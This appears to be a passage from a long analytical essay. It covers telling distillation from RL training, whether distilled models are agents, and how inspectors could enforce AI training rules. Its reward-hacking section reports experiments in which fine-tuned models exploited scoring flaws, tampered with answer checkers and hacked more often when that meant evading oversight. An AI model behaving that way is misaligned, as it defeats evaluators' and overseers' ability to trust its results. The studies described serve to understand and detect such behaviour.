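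A second test on R1 has the same weakness. o1 and o3 use unusually many characters outside ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and symbols. Rawat and colleagues compared how well a model predicts o1's answers with these characters intact and with them replaced by codes, relative to a reference model. The gap was between 0.057 and 0.073 for four students they had distilled from o1, at most 0.037 for models with no expected link to o1, and 0.937 for R1. A gap 13 times larger than in a known student suggests that something besides distillation contributed. The choice of reference model is a likely cause, because changing it raised the gap for GPT-OSS-120B from 0.32 to 0.83. Repeating both tests on R1 with V3-Base as the reference would be more informative.

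If a model names another company's model when asked what it is, that is weak evidence of distillation. The web contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as ChatGPT, so a model may give that name because it is the most likely continuation. Direct RL on mathematics wouldn't penalise that answer. The investigator can ask the starting checkpoint the same question, and if it gives the same name, the later training may not be the cause. Giving the correct name is not evidence against distillation, since a developer can delete the teacher's name from the traces or add a few examples with the right one.

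### RL before or after distillation

A teacher can remain recognisable in a student's outputs after later RL. Jang and colleagues tested twelve public models that other groups had developed from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Ten of them were trained further with rewards or self-play, without any more text from R1. The table shows how many of the twelve each method traced to R1, with two sets of prompts of each kind.

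| Method | Reference | Mathematics prompts | Conversation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | None | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Rawat and colleagues' test | Original Qwen base | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Rawat and colleagues' test | R1-distilled parent | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

SCOUT gives the same answer for a model that stopped at distillation as for one that went on to RL, so identifying R1 as the teacher doesn't rule out later RL. Further SFT is more likely than RL to remove the teacher's mark. In some of Jang and colleagues' experiments, it made the earlier teacher impossible to identify.

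In the last row, the reference has already learned from the teacher, so R1's influence is in both checkpoints and cancels. An investigator with several checkpoints could use this to date the distillation. If R1 stands out relative to the original base but not relative to a later checkpoint, the model probably learned from R1 before the later one was saved. This wouldn't show whether the rest of the training was RL.

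RL done before distillation would be no easier to detect with this test, which measures only how much more likely each candidate's text became between the reference and the finished model. If a developer trained a base model by RL and then fine-tuned it on R1's traces, R1's text would still become much more likely, and the score would not separately indicate the RL.

Identifying a teacher also doesn't show how much the student learned from it. A developer might fine-tune a model briefly on R1's traces to set the format, then use RL to develop most of its ability. The test could correctly identify R1 even though R1 had contributed little to what the model can do, since 32 examples were enough to identify the teacher in Rawat and colleagues' experiment.

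## Whether a distilled model is less of an agent than its teacher

A developer whose model learned only from a teacher's traces might say that it isn't really an agent. On this view, the teacher learned to reach goals, while the student only learned to write text that looks like the teacher's. The argument has three premises:

1. RL selects policies for how well they reach a goal. (A policy is the rule by which a system chooses its next action from what it has observed so far.)
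2. Distillation only copies text.
3. Copying text does not copy the pursuit of a goal.

The conclusion is that a distilled model is not an agent in the sense its teacher is. Whether this follows from the premises depends partly on what "agent" means, but the premises also have problems.

### Selection, copying and goals

The RL gradient supports the claim that RL selects for goals, since a developer who scored different outcomes would get a different model. But a policy that RL selected for reaching one goal may pursue another. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a well-known case in which an agent in a video game got a reward only for collecting a coin, which was normally at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level. So we can't tell what the finished policy pursues from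 what RL rewarded, and we have to look at its behaviour, as we would with a distilled model.

It is true that a student never acts during plain distillation, and that nothing depends on what its output would have achieved. But an agent's traces contain tool calls, which have effects when software executes them. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, write a trace as a repeated cycle of a thought $r_t$, an action $a_t$ and an observation $o_t$, such as a search result or an error message. They train the student $p_S$ to minimise

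$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\,\tau} \sum_t \log p_S(r_t, a_t \mid x, \tau_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the task and $\tau_{<t}$ is everything that has happened in the trace so far. The sum leaves out the observations, because the environment produces those. The student thus learns what to think and do next, given the task and what it has seen, and a rule of that kind is a policy. "Only copies text" is an odd description of copying a policy, even if the copy is reliable only in situations like those in the traces.

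Selection for reaching goals also affects the traces before the student trains on them. Rewards shaped what an RL-trained teacher writes, and filtering usually removes its failed traces.

Premise 3 is most plausible when the student has only memorised its traces. Such a student would repeat the teacher's steps even after circumstances had made them useless, much as a record of a chess game is no help against an opponent who plays differently. But memorising isn't enough to predict what a competent agent will do in thousands of different situations. If every trace ends in working code, a good way to predict the next step on an unfamiliar program is to work out what would make that program work. Students will vary in how much of this they learn, and we can't use the premise to predict how much.

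Bengio and colleagues raise a version of this objection about ordinary language models. People are agents, so a model that imitates human writing imitates agents with goals. It may infer from the context what a certain kind of person would want and write accordingly, even if the prompt never mentions that goal. They expect such a model to pick up common human goals, including self-preservation.

Yet they also hold that a model trained only to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal, and likelihood training rewards only accurate prediction. The two claims are compatible because scaffolding, the software around a model, can put a goal in the prompt, carry out the model's output as an action and add the result to the next prompt. The model then produces what a person with that goal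 would probably have written, and the whole system pursues the goal.

A model distilled from an RL-trained agent should need less of this help from the prompt. Human writers have many conflicting goals, so a prompt has to pick one out. In nearly all of its successful traces, the teacher is trying to finish the assigned task, so a student that imitates them well will tend to try to finish its assigned task by default. Bengio and colleagues don't discuss this case, but this conclusion seems to follow from their account.

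They also warn that a model trained by imitation can become more capable than whoever it imitates, since it can combine many sources, use tools and run as many copies. In one modest example, DeepSeek's Dev3 checkpoint outscored the RL model whose traces it had learned from.

### Agency as a disposition

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us predict its behaviour, an approach he called the "intentional stance". On this view, whether a system is an agent depends on how it behaves in various circumstances, regardless of how it came to behave that way.

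*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses some of Dennett's examples. It doesn't help to say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because we would still have to explain why it falls in a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the room is cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. The paper's clearest example of a reactive system for which the intentional stance is useful is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description would be an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. DeepMind first trained that network to predict human experts' moves and later improved it by RL, and the short description is useful for both versions.

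Orseau and colleagues turn the idea into a calculation. A "device" is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An "agent" is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes one of the best actions for reaching it. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand,

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d},$$

where $M_g$ is the average probability that the goal descriptions give to the observed actions and $M_d$ is the average for the device descriptions. With $M_g$ at one in 1,000 and $M_d$ at one in 99,000, the system is an agent with 99% probability. Their experiments used a small grid with four possible goals and about $10^{14}$ deterministic device rules. A system that keeps heading for one goal soon looks like an agent, because the device descriptions spread their probability over so many other things it might have done.

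This calculation uses only inputs and outputs, so a teacher and student that behave the same way get the same probability of being an agent.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure agency by degree. Their score is the improvement over random guessing when we predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. For a single choice among $n$ actions,

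$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\log \pi_\beta(d \mid s) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\Big], \qquad \pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid d,\, s]}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $s$ is what it observes, $d$ is its action and $U$ is the value of the outcome. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the comparison policy $\pi_\beta$ pursues $U$, so an imperfect agent can still count as having goals under this measure.

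Their example is a mouse that sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores $\log 2$, or 0.69. One that does so 80% of the time scores 0.19. Using the same formula, we get 0.49 for a student that copies a perfect teacher but errs 5% of the time. So an imperfect copy is less of an agent than its teacher on this measure because it makes errors, and an RL model whose training stopped early would lose points in the same way.

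MacDermott and colleagues took the best policy for a grid of 40 squares and made it act at random some of the time, then scored it against whichever goal best fitted its behaviour. The score was 26.1 with 10% random actions, 2.9 with 50% and 0.09 with 90%.

A distilled model can also score higher than one trained by direct RL, as in DeepSeek's comparison on Qwen2.5-32B. If the goal is a correct answer, the distilled model in that comparison would probably look more goal-directed than the RL model.

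The score depends heavily on which outcomes the investigator considers. Any policy that never acts at random is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so there is little point in scoring a language model against the text it writes. It would be better to score it on whether its code passes the tests. Easy goals also provide weak evidence. When MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal from one square to four, the best policy's score against that goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would have reached it anyway. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, so records alone are not enough.

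*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems with this definition, and argues that no method can measure goal-directedness objectively, including methods that look for goals inside the model. If so, whether a student is an agent depends on the observer. An investigator could still apply one measure to teacher and student, with the same outcomes and environment, and report which scores higher.

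### Agency and the training process

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. They think it is a mistake to look only at what a system does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is ideally suited to blocking the water, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

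They too use a mouse as an example. It starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way 25% of the time. Going right gets the cheese in 70% of trials. Suppose the experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse learns this over repeated trials. Going right would now get the cheese in only 30% of trials, so an agent would switch to going left.

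The developer's argument is most plausible under this definition, because RL adapts a policy to the effects of its actions and plain distillation does not. But Kenton and colleagues say that a finished RL policy generally isn't an agent, because its weights are frozen and it cannot adapt. They consider the training process that produced it to be the agent. They treat thermostats the same way. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, the thermostat would go on as before, but designers who had known about the change would have built it differently. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when taken together with its design process. They add that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires considering the process that created a system as well as the system itself.

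Whether a distilled model is less of an agent than its teacher therefore depends on how much of its history we include. In a hypothetical software environment, the effects of two commands, "archive" and "delete", were swapped before anyone trained a model to use them.

| What we count as the system | Would the RL teacher act differently? | Would the distilled student act differently? |
|---|---|---|
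| The finished weights | No | No |
| The weights and their own training stage, with the student's dataset fixed | Yes | No |
| The weights and everything that led to them | Yes | Yes, because the teacher's traces would differ |

The conclusion that only the teacher is an agent depends on the middle row, and it is hard to justify stopping there. A thermostat adapts only through its designers, which is no more direct than a student adapting through its teacher. Treating the dataset as fixed is also somewhat artificial. Kang and colleagues discarded traces with wrong answers, so even with an unchanged teacher, a different environment could have left different traces in the dataset.

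A defender could reply that including so much history makes almost anything an agent. If ovens worked differently, the author of a cookbook would have written different recipes, but a cookbook isn't an agent. That seems right, since the book would not adapt without its author. But the same reasoning applies to frozen weights, including the teacher's, so it gives us no reason to call the teacher an agent but deny that the student is one.

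MacDermott and colleagues object instead that Kenton and colleagues' method requires the modeller to mark some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that decides where the cheese goes, without defining what a mechanism is. In the mouse example, the method finds an agent when the modeller marks these variables and none when the modeller leaves them out, although the situation is essentially the same.

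Language models complicate the first row of the table because they can change their behaviour within a single run. An agent that tries to archive a file and reads "file permanently deleted" might use the other command next time, with no change to its weights. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and smaller versions of both began to exploit flaws in their instructions after reflecting on their earlier attempts in the prompt, without having been trained on a series of such tasks. So a frozen model with a memory of its recent actions may pass Kenton and colleagues' test. An investigator can run that test on a student directly, without deciding whether adaptation through a teacher counts.

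### Two checkpoints with identical outputs

Suppose one checkpoint came from RL and another from distillation, but both give the same probability to every possible next token after every text. Orseau and colleagues' calculation and MacDermott and colleagues' score must then be the same for both. Given the same tools and prompts, the two would also be equally likely to take any action, such as copying themselves to another server.

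If selecting an RL checkpoint for reaching goals gives it those goals, distillation can apparently pass them on to a student that was never selected that way. In biology, we say that hearts are for pumping blood because animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants. No one selected the particular heart in your chest, but it inherited its function from hearts that natural selection had favoured.

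The two checkpoints could respond differently to the same further training, even if they currently behave identically. For example, a network that multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, computes the same function whether the weights are (2, 2) or (1, 4). With an input of 1, a small gradient step of size $\eta$ that raises the output changes the product by about $\eta(a^2 + b^2)$, which is $8\eta$ for the first pair and $17\eta$ for the second. This might matter a lot to someone planning to retrain the checkpoints, but the cause is a difference in weights, which could also arise between two RL runs.

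An investigator can compare two models only on inputs that someone has tested. If the models agree on 1,000 decisions drawn at random from normal use, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 0.3% of such decisions. At a rate of 0.3%, an agent making 200 independent decisions in a run would still depart from the other model's choices at least once in about 45% of runs. A single departure can matter. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if different actions at the start lead them into different situations. Random testing also provides little evidence about situations that rarely occur in normal use.

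Training history is evidence about how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tested. It gives us only weak reason to expect that an RL-trained model will keep finding ways to get what earned it rewards, and that a distilled one will follow its teacher in familiar situations and behave more like its starting checkpoint elsewhere. For example, the agent in the coin game was trained with RL, yet it surprised its developers as soon as they moved the coin. A student can also sometimes pick up, through subliminal learning, a trait that is never mentioned in its traces.

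### Tool use learned from traces

Kang and colleagues tested whether small models can learn to act by imitation. They prompted a teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to solve problems by searching Wikipedia or writing Python code, reading the result and continuing. They collected one trace for each of 3,000 questions and fine-tuned students with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on the traces that reached correct answers. Other students learned from the teacher's written reasoning without tools. Two of the eight test sets resembled the training questions, and the other six were less familiar.

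Before training, most students smaller than 7B could not act effectively when prompted to, and often wrote actions that were incorrect or that the software couldn't read. After training, the 0.5B agent matched a 1.5B student trained only on reasoning, the 1.5B agent matched a 3B one, and the 3B agent did better than a 7B one. The advantage was clearest on the less familiar test sets.

Some of this gain comes from the tools, since the teacher's average rose from 39.5% to 46.0% when it could use them. But the tool-using students also beat students that had learned from reasoning and could read retrieved documents, so access to information doesn't explain the whole gain. The students had to learn when to search, what to compute and how to use the answer.

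Small agents often write code that fails, so Kang and colleagues' full method also selects among actions at run time. At each step, the student proposes eight actions, and the software drops those that produce errors and picks one with the most common result. This software supplies some of the reliability that RL might otherwise have built into the weights. An investigator who tests the weights without it could underestimate what the system can do.

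The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can turn a model that can't use tools into one that can. It doesn't quite answer the question about RL teachers, because the teacher, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, acted as an agent because of its prompt, and the paper doesn't present it as a model that RL had trained to use tools. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a student would also acquire the persistence or ingenuity of a teacher that had learned through long trial and error.

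Bengio and colleagues describe three "pillars of agency" on which a student can be compared with its teacher: affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Affordances come from the software around the model, so Kang and colleagues could give their students the same search and code tools as the teacher. A smaller student will usually be less intelligent. Bengio and colleagues mention distilling a narrow model from a general one as a way to restrict an agent's intelligence and so make it safer, but they still treat the narrow system as an agent and don't think the restriction removes all the risk.

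### Reward hacking learned from demonstrations

Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, such as by writing code that detects the tests instead of solving the problem. People usually attribute it to RL, in which a model discovers through trial and error which outputs score well. If imitation can also produce reward hacking, then copying text can pass on at least one kind of goal pursuit.

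In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) built a set of demonstrations of harmless reward hacking, in tasks such as writing poetry and coding simple functions. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the set has 1,073 tasks of 35 types, and only 100 of the tasks involve coding. Taylor and colleagues used SFT to train two versions of GPT-4.1 and two Qwen3 models on these examples. Their summary, *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs*, reports that the models then exploited new kinds of scoring flaws, and that some became misaligned in other ways.

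A poem and a Python function have little wording in common, but the demonstrations share a relation between the answer and the scoring method. The models seem to have learned that relation well enough to apply it elsewhere, which is hard to describe as copying text. If their habit of giving the grader whatever it measures adjusts to each new scoring method, it is a disposition to pursue high scores. That is enough for either of the dispositional measures above, even if, as a sceptic could say, the models don't want a high score.

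Training a model to exploit tasks where doing so causes only minor harm can also make it hack more often when hacking requires serious harm. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, such training raised GPT-4.1's rate of reward hacking on serious-harm tasks from 28% to 78%. Fine-tuning only on tasks without oversight also raised the model's rate of hacking when it had to evade oversight to do so, from 23% to 50%.

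A distilled model could pick up the behaviour without its developer noticing. *Countdown-Code* uses an environment where a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its answer. Students learned to tamper when as little as 1% of their distillation data showed tampering. Later RL brought the behaviour back, amplified it and made it generalise further. Developers who keep only traces that pass the tests would tend to keep these examples, because tampering makes them pass.

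The strength of the effect varies between models. In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI tested models on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. After SFT, OpenAI's GPT-OSS models applied reward hacking to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen3 models did. EleutherAI also found it harder than expected to produce reward hacking by RL, and suspects this may be because the Qwen3 models generalised less readily. The starting checkpoint may therefore matter as much as the choice between RL and imitation.

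None of these experiments directly compares an RL-trained teacher with its own student. Taylor and colleagues built their demonstrations to study reward hackers, so the pattern was probably easier to learn than it would be from ordinary traces. But premise 3 is a general claim that copying text doesn't copy goal pursuit, and these experiments are good evidence against it.

### Compounding errors

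The best evidence for a difference between teacher and student concerns long tasks. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that an imitator's actions affect what it observes next. Standard learning theory assumes that examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. This assumption fails once a mistake leads the imitator into situations its teacher would not have reached.

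A simple calculation shows how bad this can get. Suppose a student errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step while it is in familiar situations, and never recovers after an error. The expected number of steps it spends off course, in a task of $T$ steps, is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t\big) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2} \quad \text{when } \varepsilon T \text{ is small.}$$

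If the student has a 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers, it spends about 0.5 of 10 steps off course, but about 37 of 100. If it recovered from each error immediately, the figures would be 0.1 and 1. A student that looks almost as good as its teacher on short tasks could therefore be far worse on long ones. RL, by contrast, trains the model on situations that its own mistakes lead to, and can reward it for recovering.

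The student stops making progress towards the goal once it leaves the teacher's path because its training data contain too few examples of recovery. The failure may look like a lack of agency, but this explanation is simpler. Ross and colleagues address the problem with an iterative method that aims for good performance in the situations the learner's own actions produce. On-policy distillation does something similar without a reward. If either method removes the problem, the student lacked suitable data rather than a history of rewards. Kang and colleagues' format can also teach some recovery, because a teacher's trace may include an error message and the corrected code that follows.

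Comparisons of SFT and RL on unfamiliar tasks give some further support for a difference. Huan and colleagues' RL model kept its abilities outside mathematics much better than their SFT models did. However, the comparison also involved differences in learning rate and answer format, and most of the tasks required a single answer rather than a long series of actions. An advantage on harder tasks also doesn't have to come from rewards. Piskorz and colleagues' student models gained one on arithmetic puzzles by learning from their own text, before receiving any reward.

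A better experiment would compare an RL-trained teacher with two students, one trained on the teacher's traces and one trained by on-policy distillation. All three would first have to perform equally well on familiar tasks. The experimenters could then swap the effects of two commands partway through a task and let each model see the results. If the teacher changed commands while both students kept using the old one, the students would be less adaptive, and so less agentic in Kenton and colleagues' sense. If only the student trained on the teacher's traces failed to adapt, the likely cause would be that it had never practised in situations produced by its own actions.

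## What the distinction is worth to an inspector

The rule in force determines how much an inspector gains from knowing how a developer trained a model. A process rule forbids a training method, such as RL on agent tasks, in which a model acts through tools over many steps. A system rule forbids a kind of model, such as a general autonomous agent, however its developer made it. A finding that a model was distilled can matter a lot under a process rule but hardly at all under a system rule.

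### A ban on a training process

Suppose company A trains a teacher by RL on agent tasks and distils it into a student using the teacher's traces. Company B does no RL but fine-tunes its own base model on the same traces. Whether either company has broken a rule about the training process depends on how the rule is worded.

| What the rule forbids | A's teacher | A's student | B's student |
|---|---|---|---|
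| Releasing a model that had this RL | Breaks it if released | Complies | Complies |
| Doing this RL at all | A has broken it | A has broken it, through the teacher | B complies |
| Doing this RL, or training on the traces of a model that had it | A has broken it | A has broken it | B has broken it |

Under the first wording, a finding of "distilled" is evidence of the student's compliance but not proof, because an RL stage before or after a long distillation run may be undetectable. Under the second, the inspector has to find out who trained the teacher. Under the third, the distillation itself is the offence, provided the inspector can show that RL on agent tasks produced the teacher.

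The third wording also needs a lower limit on how much of a teacher's text counts. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages it used to train V3-Base. If any amount counted, most models trained on recent web pages would probably break the rule. Lawmakers could require intent or set a minimum quantity, but the existing tests for recognising a teacher measure neither. One of them identified a teacher after 32 training examples.

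Some rules would depend on both the training process and the resulting system. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, asks how governments could verify rules on large training runs. Under one of his example rules, a model trained by RL on code generation with more than a set amount of computation must not exceed a set score on chosen benchmarks. A distilled student has had none of that RL, so it could exceed the score legally unless the rule also counted its teacher's training.

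### A ban on a kind of system

Under a system rule, the inspector has to test what the model does. Two models that act alike get the same classification under behavioural definitions of agency, and small models have learned to use tools from traces alone. The test should include the software that the model would normally run with, because that software supplies the model's tools and can correct some of its mistakes.

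The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, is mostly a system rule. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or one that could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power.

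The bill also bans systems that fall short of this but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article critical of the bill, says this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another is the ability to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

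All five are things a system can do, so the ban would cover a distilled model that can do one of them just as it would cover its teacher. The word "possess" would presumably also cover someone who downloaded the distilled model and did no training. Agency is not one of the five, so autonomy alone would not bring an agent under the ban if it books travel competently but can't do any of the listed things, whether it was distilled or trained with RL.

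Sanders and Casar's earlier summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level capabilities across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, testing a checkpoint as it stands isn't enough, because a very small amount of further training can change a distilled model considerably. On-policy distillation, for example, raised R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 by ten points while barely changing its weights. The inspector would also have to fine-tune a copy and test it. Shavit suggests this too, listing benchmarks that include fine-tuning the model on a particular task.

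The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI uses a different criterion. Stan reports that it would apply to systems trained with $10^{25}$ or more operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student on 4.3 billion tokens for two to three passes took about $2 \times 10^{21}$ operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold. Whether such a student counts as advanced therefore depends almost entirely on whether the total includes the training of its starting checkpoint and its teacher. If the total leaves out the teacher, a student could fall below the threshold even though its abilities came from a model far above it.

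Casar has also proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, which Reason describes as AI that iteratively designs and builds better AI. The larger bill uses the term once, without defining it. A ban on recursive self-improvement would be closer to a process rule, and distillation might be the step that violates it. DeepSeek's Dev3 checkpoint learned from an earlier model's traces and then outscored that model on AIME 2024. This is a weak example of AI building AI because people designed and ran the training, but a definition would have to specify how much of the work an AI must do.

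The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress in its present form (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). But the choice of wording will probably come up elsewhere. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that ControlAI, a group campaigning against superintelligence, is working with legislators in several countries on similar bans.

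### Uses for the training history

Checkpoint tests are probably most useful for checking what a developer has declared. Roll Call reports that the Sanders and Casar bill would require firms to submit plans before developing advanced systems, and such a plan might well include the training recipe. The inspector then only has to test whether the checkpoint fits the declared history, instead of choosing among every possible one. The declaration can also supply the starting checkpoint, learning rate, number of steps and weight decay, which are the main confounders in the published comparisons. If a developer declares a long distillation run at a high learning rate, but 85% of the weights are unchanged, something in the declaration is probably wrong. The inspector can repeat a small part of the declared run to see how many weights should have changed.

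This already works on public models. A count of identical weights showed which of two possible checkpoints the UniReason RL model had almost certainly started from.

The training history can also help the inspector look for unreported computation. A capable model with a small declared training budget is suspicious if the developer says it learned by direct RL from a weak base. It is much less suspicious if the developer distilled it, because someone else may have done most of the computation when training the teacher. The inspector should ask for the teacher's name. If the teacher is a public model, its own developer has already accounted for that computation. If nobody can identify the teacher, the developer under inspection may have an undeclared model, although a failed search is weak evidence of that because the list of candidates may be incomplete.

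If a student behaves dangerously, identifying its teacher helps an inspector find other models to check. If the student picked up a habit from the teacher's traces, such as tampering with tests, the teacher's other students might have learned it too, and so might further-trained versions of those students. An apparent match to a teacher can't settle who is responsible by itself, because two students of the same hidden teacher can each look like the other's source, and because the student's developer chose which traces to use.

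Finally, the training history can help an inspector with limited time decide what to test next. For a distilled model, the inspector might begin with the teacher's known faults, then try long tasks in which the student has to recover from its own mistakes. For an RL-trained model, the inspector might start by changing the environment so that the old way of earning a reward no longer achieves the task, as researchers did when they moved the coin in the video game. The history is only a reason to run some tests earlier, since a distilled model can also exploit a scoring flaw and an RL-trained one can also fail to recover from an error.

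### Base rates and error rates

Suppose a process rule is in force and 5% of checkpoints break it. A test flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Of 1,000 checkpoints, 50 break the rule and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 that comply. Only 45 of the 140 flagged checkpoints, or 32%, are true cases:

$$P(\text{breaks rule} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.9}{0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.95 \times 0.1} \approx 0.32.$$

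How often a flag is right depends heavily on how common violations are. With the same test, a flag would be right 8% of the time if 1% of checkpoints broke the rule, and 69% of the time if 20% did. The test is more useful for clearing checkpoints. In the example, only five of the 860 unflagged checkpoints (0.6%) break the rule.

The harm done by false flags therefore depends on what the inspector does with a flag. If it leads only to a request for training records, 95 unnecessary requests may be acceptable to find 45 violations. If it leads to a penalty, about two-thirds of the penalties would fall on developers who complied. Cappelletti reports that violations of the Sanders and Casar bill could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases.

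A second test could help. If it had the same error rates as the first and independent errors, a checkpoint that failed both would be a true case 81% of the time. But errors in tests on the same checkpoint may well coincide. A short distillation run at a low learning rate would tend to leave many weights unchanged, the spectrum nearly as it was and the activations close to the base model's, so all three measurements might wrongly suggest RL. Searching the model's outputs for signs of a teacher should be a more nearly independent test, because it doesn't measure the size of the update.

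The 90% and 10% are invented, and the published studies don't provide real figures to replace them. The papers on weight counts and spectra report measurements for particular models but don't set a threshold in advance and test it on new ones. In Zhu and colleagues' table of weight counts, a threshold of 30% unchanged weights correctly sorts all twelve rows, nine from RL and three from SFT. But with no false alarms among only three SFT models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. The same threshold would misclassify the on-policy distillation runs from DeepScaleR, JustRL and Qwen3-32B as RL, because they left between 52% and 83% of the weights unchanged.

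Some of the studies on outputs report error rates, but for questions other than whether a model was distilled or trained directly with reinforcement learning. Rawat and colleagues' false-alarm rate of five in 19 is for distilled students whose teacher was missing from the list of candidates, not for models that never had a teacher. Zhang, Choi and colleagues' rates are for detecting whether a question was in the training data, not how the model learned from it.

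The rule in the example forbids RL on agent tasks but allows it on mathematics. Most of the public RL models in these studies were trained on mathematics or code, and nobody has shown that this training can be told apart from RL on tool use by examining the weights. So even a perfect RL detector would wrongly flag every developer who used RL only for permitted tasks. An inspector could look for signs that the model was trained on particular agent prompts, but the detector built for RL prompts identifies distillation prompts about as well.

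If 5% of checkpoints break the rule and a test catches 90% of them, the test can flag at most about 0.5% of compliant checkpoints for 90% of its flags to be correct. To show this with 95% confidence, researchers would have to run the test on about 570 compliant checkpoints without a false alarm. *GRRR*, one of the larger studies, covers 29 training stages. The compliant checkpoints would also need to resemble those that developers produce under the rule. If a ban on RL made on-policy distillation more popular, false alarms would become more common even with the same test.

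### Training records

An inspector can learn things from a developer's records that the finished weights don't reveal. Shavit proposes that developers keep a transcript of every large training run, with the training data, the settings (including the random seed) and the intermediate checkpoints. He lists the share of steps trained by RL among the properties an inspector could then check. That share is close to the exact quantity an inspector needs to apply a process rule.

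A transcript is useful only if the inspector can tell it is genuine. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes one way to check this, proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues had proposed earlier. The developer supplies an encrypted series of checkpoints, the data used between consecutive checkpoints, and the state of the optimiser. The inspector starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next, and rejects the proof if the result differs too much from the stored weights.

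Repeating every segment would take as much compute as the original training, so the inspector has to choose which ones to repeat. A random choice can miss a short stage. If 1% of the segments are false, a random check of 100 segments misses every false one 37% of the time, and a check of 300 misses them all 5% of the time. Choosing the segments with the largest weight changes would be worse for enforcing a ban on RL, because RL usually changes the weights less than SFT does. A better method would be to sample some segments from every declared stage and look closely at any stage whose purpose is unclear.

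*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines "Proof-of-Training-Data", a broader category covering any protocol that lets a developer convince an inspector which data produced a set of weights. The paper offers two tools. First, the developer commits to a random seed before training, and so can't pick one afterwards to suit a false account. Second, the inspector checks for overfitting, because models temporarily overfit to data they have just been trained on. If a checkpoint predicts a batch of text unusually well soon after the declared time of training on it, the developer probably did train on it then. These procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on proof of learning.

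The seed would be especially valuable for LoRA fine-tuning, because Nikolich and colleagues found that changing only the seed can produce an update in a very different direction. An inspector who repeated the run without the seed might wrongly conclude that the developer had lied about the recipe.

Intermediate checkpoints would also help with the tests on weights, because the inspector could use them to separate a small RL update from a large distillation update, as DeepSeek's published checkpoint allows for DeepScaleR. A checkpoint every few hundred steps would make this possible even for a stage that the developer hadn't mentioned.

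It is harder to tell RL from on-policy distillation, since the two can produce similar updates even when the inspector has the right starting checkpoint. For this the inspector needs rollouts, which are the responses sampled during training, together with whatever scores they received. A simple calculation can check that a rollout really came from the stated checkpoint $\pi_i$. For a text of $N$ tokens, compute

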